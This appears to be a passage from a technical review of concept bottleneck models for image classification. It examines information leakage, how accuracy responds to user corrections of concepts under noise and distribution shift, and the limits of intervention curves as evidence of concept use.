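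In the results table from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, a standard CBM has a larger area under the intervention curve than MixCEM on noisy CIFAR-10 pictures (71.3 against 68.5), and ProbCBM is marginally ahead on noisy faces. This conflicts with their statement that MixCEM had the largest area on every task. On CIFAR-10, MixCEM also stayed below the concept-only network at every stage of correction. They suspect this was because the concept labels, which came from CLIP, were noisy.

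MixCEM's accuracy on noisy images depends mostly on the user's corrections. Before any correction, it was right on only 11.6% of the noisy birds and 16.7% of the noisy animals, slightly below the CEM on the animals. With 40% of the concept groups corrected, it reached 41% and 45%. A user who corrects only one or two concepts would still get a wrong answer most of the time. Partial correction also carries risks on ordinary images.

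MixCEM's other drawbacks are modest. On clean images without corrections, it was at most about 2 points less accurate than the best concept-based model on most tasks, and its concept predictions were usually slightly worse. On the full bird task, an epoch of training took 50 seconds compared with 30 for the CEM, and each prediction took about 4% longer. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues note that a person can't correct a concept that noise has made unreadable, and that corrected models don't always regain the accuracy they have on clean images. On AwA2, corrected accuracy was 98.5% on clean images but 83.7% on noisy ones.

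### Blur, new digits and changed backgrounds

Besides adding random specks, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues blurred, rotated and rescaled the test images and reduced their resolution. MixCEM again responded best to corrections overall. On images reduced to a quarter of their size, its lead over the CEM and IntCEM reached about 20 points after full correction.

In another test, they trained models to judge whether the sum of 11 handwritten digits exceeded a threshold, with only five of the digits labelled as concepts. They then replaced the handwritten digits with photographs of house numbers. After full correction, MixCEM's task AUC was about 7 points above IntCEM's and 3 above ProbCBM's. It was 31 points above the CEM's, but they had trouble getting the CEM to work on this task at all.

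Changed backgrounds are a different problem, because the bird remains easy to see. TravelingBirds, which Koh and colleagues made from CUB, gives each species one type of background in training and a different one in the test. With 22 concepts, MixCEM was the most accurate model on the new backgrounds, and after full correction it led IntCEM by more than 10 points. With all 112 concepts, the standard, hybrid and ProbCBM models were more accurate than MixCEM before correction. The fixed vectors probably explain more of MixCEM's success here than the entropy weight does, because a new background need not increase the encoder's uncertainty about a wing. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also credit the fixed vectors, which can't carry information about the background.

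The background test is relevant to the concern about spurious patterns, which Espinosa Zarlenga sets aside in the position paper. A leaky head can learn to predict a species from an aircraft carrier in the background, and correcting the wing colour doesn't remove the aircraft carrier's influence on the prediction.

### What this means for removing or keeping leakage

These experiments are strong evidence against allowing unrestricted leakage in any model whose inputs may change. A developer who saw only the intervention curves for clean images would choose a CEM over a standard CBM on both reduced tasks, but the CEM would be less accurate on noisy images after a user had corrected every concept. For a hospital that expects a new scanner or images of uneven quality, that difference could matter more than several points of accuracy on clean test data.

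On the reduced tasks, MixCEM was more accurate than the standard CBM on clean images with no corrections, by 18 points for the birds and 12 for the animals, and it stayed ahead on noisy images after full correction. Its safeguards limit when leaked information reaches the head and train the head to work without it, so these results don't show that designers must remove leakage. Another option is the residual channel of Havasi and colleagues, which a user could average out when an image looks abnormal. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues did not include that design in their comparison.

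*Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026) limits the leak differently. Its model uses the image to choose among a few simple formulas, which then take only the concepts as input. With nine AwA2 concepts, going from one linear formula to two raised accuracy from 74.2% to 97.3%, so even a choice between two formulas can carry a lot of information from outside the concepts. A noisy image could lead the model to choose the wrong formula, and correcting the concepts would not change that choice.

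Marcou and colleagues' residual model passes only 0s and 1s through its residual channel, so no single value can become as extreme as the −5 in the example. Unfamiliar combinations of 0s and 1s can still occur, and the covariances that update the residual after a correction come from the same noisy image. Marcou and colleagues compared their model with CEMs but not with MixCEM, and they used only ordinary test images.

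The evidence for MixCEM comes from the group that designed it, and no outside replication seems to have appeared by late 2026. The robot generator built by Skirzyński and colleagues would suit an independent test, because it can leave one type of foot out of the training images while the true rule stays known. There is also no test on medical images. In all these experiments the oracle's corrections were always right, even for noisy images, whereas a radiologist reading a grainy X-ray will sometimes enter the wrong finding.

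## Whether a rising intervention curve shows that concepts are used as meant

Most comparisons between these models rest on intervention curves, but researchers interpret the curves differently. Espinosa Zarlenga treats the response to correction as a practical test of whether a model uses its concepts correctly. Parisini and colleagues hold that a falling curve always signals leakage, but that a rising one doesn't rule it out. Their claim about rising curves holds up well, but their claim about falling curves is too strong.

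### What a falling curve establishes

A model without leakage can still lose accuracy under correction. This happened to the model with values of 0.3 and 0.7 and the one with logits of 8 and −8, because correction gave their heads numbers that they had never received in training. The model with logits lost accuracy even after a full correction.

To infer leakage from a fall, one needs a further premise about the head. Let A₀ be accuracy before any correction and A_best the highest accuracy that any head could reach from the true concepts alone. If the encoder's values contain nothing about the task beyond what the true concepts jointly contain, no head can do better with those values than the best head does with the true concepts, so

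A₀ ≤ A_best

After a full correction, an ordinary CBM's head receives exactly the true concepts. If it used them as well as possible, its accuracy would be A_best, which could not be lower than A₀ unless the old values contained extra information. A fall in accuracy therefore means that they did, that the head handles true values badly, or both.

If a model's accuracy before correction, A₀, is higher than A_best, the model must be leaking, whatever its intervention curve looks like. Kalampalikis and colleagues define leakage by this comparison, but it can miss leakage when the concept set is complete, as in the either-or model.

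The result for the standard CBM with nine AwA2 concepts is less clear. Full correction lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 69.6%, but a separate network given only the true concepts reached 76.4%. A better head could therefore have kept almost all of the original accuracy after correction, so the drop doesn't prove leakage. The model probably did leak, since it nearly matched that network while using imperfect concept estimates. But this inference relies on the comparison with the network, and it would be the same if the intervention curve had risen.

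A dip partway along the curve is weaker evidence than a low endpoint, because a dip can also come from errors that cancel each other out or from an oracle that writes 0 for every body part hidden in the photograph.

### Alignment leakage

Concept Embedding Models (CEMs) are the main reason to distrust a rising curve. Parisini and colleagues found that a CEM's concept vectors cluster by task label, so the vector that a correction selects may already contain much of the answer. This leakage is part of the CEM's design. They also describe a less obvious kind, alignment leakage, in which a model that meets corrections during training learns to attach task information to the corrected state itself. Accuracy can then rise because of that information, even if the model doesn't use the concepts as meant.

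This could happen through RandInt, the random corrections used to train CEMs. When a concept is corrected during training, its task gradient reaches only the vector for the true state, so each vector may become good at indicating the species only for the birds whose true label selects it.

In an invented example, a CEM has to distinguish two equally common species, and its only concept is "black wing". Half the birds of each species have black wings, so wing colour gives no evidence of the species. Each of the concept's two vectors contains a number that indicates one species or the other. The number is right for every bird whose true wing-colour label matches the vector and for half of the other birds. The encoder gives the correct wing colour a probability of 0.9 in 90% of birds and 0.1 in the other 10%. The head predicts the species indicated by whichever number has more weight in the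 mixture.

Before correction, the model is right on the 90% of birds whose wings it recognises and on half of the rest, so its accuracy is 95%. Entering the true wing colour always selects the reliable vector, and accuracy rises to 100%. Entering the false colour selects the other vector, and accuracy drops to 50%. The correction only determines which of two hidden guesses the head receives, but a developer who saw these three figures would conclude that the model identifies the species partly by wing colour.

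This leakage would not count as benign under Espinosa Zarlenga's own localisation condition, although a defender of leakage could reply that the user still got a better answer. Once the other concepts are known (here there are none), the true wing label adds no information about the species. The model's wing probability, however, adds about 0.27 bits to the two vectors, because it indicates which vector to trust when they disagree. The intervention loss L_int would not discourage this leakage, because the model is always right after a full correction.

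Parisini and colleagues found alignment leakage on TabularToy, their generated number task, and on the CUB birds, but not on the two sets of generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, or on the HAM10K skin lesions. Training a CEM on corrections therefore risks alignment leakage but does not always cause it. The ordinary task loss counteracts this leakage, since a model does better on uncorrected images if both vectors indicate the right species.

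One way to check whether a model uses concepts as meant would be to label a concept known to be irrelevant to the task, even in combination with the others, and correct only that concept. If accuracy rises, the gain can't come from what the concept means.

### A correctable network without a concept loss

Espinosa Zarlenga offers evidence that training for correction can give a model's values roughly the right meaning even when no loss pulls them towards the concepts. The experiment used an ordinary network for the bird task with 22 concepts, and its last hidden layer had 500 more units than there were concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga picked 22 units, assigned one concept to each, and trained the network with L_int, overwriting those units with the true labels as if the units were concept values.

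The network became correctable, and its 22 units predicted their assigned concepts with a mean AUC of 80.79% before any correction. Espinosa Zarlenga takes this as a sign of localisation and attributes it to networks' tendency to learn simple solutions.

A more specific explanation follows from the gradient. The head is a single linear layer. Let h_i be the value of unit i, w_{k,i} the weight from that unit to species k, and ŷ_k the predicted probability of species k. For a bird of species y, the derivative of the ordinary task loss is

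∂L_Y/∂h_i = Σ_k ŷ_k·w_{k,i} − w_{y,i}

Training raises h_i when the true species' weight from that unit is larger than the average weight across species, weighted by their predicted probabilities. On corrected inputs, the "black wing" unit is 1 for black-winged species and 0 for the rest, so L_int trains the head to give black-winged species larger weights from that unit. On uncorrected inputs, the ordinary task loss then raises the unit's activation for black-winged birds. The unit comes to resemble the concept because both losses train the same head.

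This makes the result easier to believe, but it also suggests a limit, since the argument relies on every bird of a species in CUB having the same concept labels. If wing colour varied within a species, the weights could reflect only how common black wings are in each species, and the unit would tend towards what is typical of the species instead of what is visible in the photograph. Espinosa Zarlenga reports the same trends on other datasets, but AwA2, SUN Attributes and the 312-attribute version of CUB also assign concept labels by class.

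Someone who wants leakage removed can cite the same experiment to argue against relying on intervention curves. An AUC of 80.79% means that the unit ranks an image without the concept above an image with it in about one pair in five. The hybrid CBM reached 93.65% with a concept loss. AUC also ignores scale, so the units' values may not be readable as probabilities. A user would have good reason to distrust the concepts the network lists, even though the network's accuracy rises when an oracle replaces them.

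The rising curve is good evidence that the head learned what a written-in label means, but much weaker evidence about what the encoder's value meant before the edit. A radiologist who uses the model's list to decide which findings to check also depends on the encoder's values.

### Which concepts the head weighs most

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the usual measures may not detect whether a model reasons from concepts as an expert would, and so also compares the heads directly. Margeloiu and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2021 and found that a joint model's concept importances matched the oracle's poorly.

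The comparison is between the hybrid CBM with 500 residual values and an independent CBM, the leak-free reference. Both have linear heads. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga took the five inputs with the largest weights in each head and counted how many the two heads shared.

| Head compared with an independent CBM's | Mean number shared among the top five |
|---|---|
| Another independent CBM, trained from a different random start | 4.45 |
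| Hybrid CBM with L_int | 4.31 |
| Hybrid CBM without L_int | 2.01 |

The independent model has only 22 inputs, but the hybrid has 522. Five inputs picked at random from those 522 would match, on average, 0.05 of the reference's five, so chance can't explain the 4.31. Espinosa Zarlenga found similar results for other numbers of top weights, and asks why the hybrid shouldn't count as interpretable if the independent model does.

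The count covers only the largest weights, but a weight's effect also depends on how much its input varies. A concept value between 0 and 1 with a weight of 3 can change a species' score by at most 3. A residual value that ranges from 0 to 20 with a weight of 0.2 can change it by 4, even though its weight would rank far below the concept's. The effects of many small residual weights can also add up. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its input would give a fairer comparison, and adding up the residual values' contributions to each decision would be better still.

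The two models recognised the 22 concepts about equally well, but the hybrid was much more accurate before correction, so the residual matters a great deal. The weights are good evidence that L_int makes the head use the concepts in much the same way as a leak-free model does, but they don't show that the concepts account for a similar share of the decision.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a leak-free model with the same incomplete concepts can't provide a fuller one. This is a fair defence of a hybrid CBM whose users know that the residual channel exists. It is less convincing for a model that shows users only a list of concepts, since they can't tell how much of each decision the list explains.

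### Writing in false values

An oracle can also enter deliberately false values. If a model relies on its concepts, its accuracy should rise with true values and fall with false ones. If it relies on other information, its accuracy should change little either way. Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) ran this test in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* on a standard CBM, a CEM and their own model, LDCBM, using CUB, AwA2 and the CelebA face photographs.

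LDCBM is a standard CBM trained with an extra penalty. The penalty sorts the image network's filters, the units that respond to visual patterns, into groups and pushes filters to respond alike within a group and differently across groups. The paper also computes an integrity score, which is high when each group serves mainly one concept and each concept's filters lie mainly in one group.

On CUB, LDCBM gained almost as much accuracy from true values as the standard CBM did, and the CEM gained less. When every value was false, LDCBM lost more accuracy than the CEM. The pattern was similar on the other two datasets. Huang and colleagues see this as consistent with less information bypassing the concepts in LDCBM. They caution that the test measures responsiveness and does not measure leakage directly. Each curve also comes from a single training run.

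This caution is justified, because the architectures alone could explain why LDCBM lost more than the CEM. Even after the oracle has overwritten every concept, the CEM's head receives vectors computed from the image, while LDCBM's head receives nothing from the image. LDCBM should therefore lose more even if its penalty has no effect.

Comparing LDCBM with the standard CBM would show the effect of the penalty. LDCBM had the higher integrity score on all three datasets (0.617 against 0.500 on CUB) but improved slightly less when given true concept values. On CUB, this may be only because it started 3.4 points higher and had less room to improve. Either way, the curves do little to support the idea that a higher integrity score makes a model more responsive to intervention.

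Models can also pass the test while leaking. An independently trained CBM should become more accurate with true concept values and less accurate with false ones, even if its encoder's values contain extra information, because its head learned from true labels. The invented CEM with the irrelevant wing colour also passes, as its accuracy rises from 95% to 100% with true values and falls to 50% with false ones.

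A CBM can also respond to interventions while relying on the wrong part of the picture. When Huang and colleagues masked the backgrounds of the bird photographs, the standard CBM's task accuracy fell from 65.3% to 36.0%, although its concept accuracy fell only from 90.8% to 85.3%. Some of this loss may come from the masked pictures being unlike anything in training. They also masked the parts of a hummingbird that certain concepts describe. Several of those concepts' logits rose, and two of the four concept predictions they display became wrong, yet the CBM still named the species correctly. One picture proves little, but this result is what we would expect if the soft values also encoded the species.

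A weak response to false values is also not always a fault. Participants in Bogani and colleagues' study sometimes changed correct concept values. A CEM that loses little accuracy from a false value would protect such users from their mistakes, though it may do so by giving less weight to what they enter.
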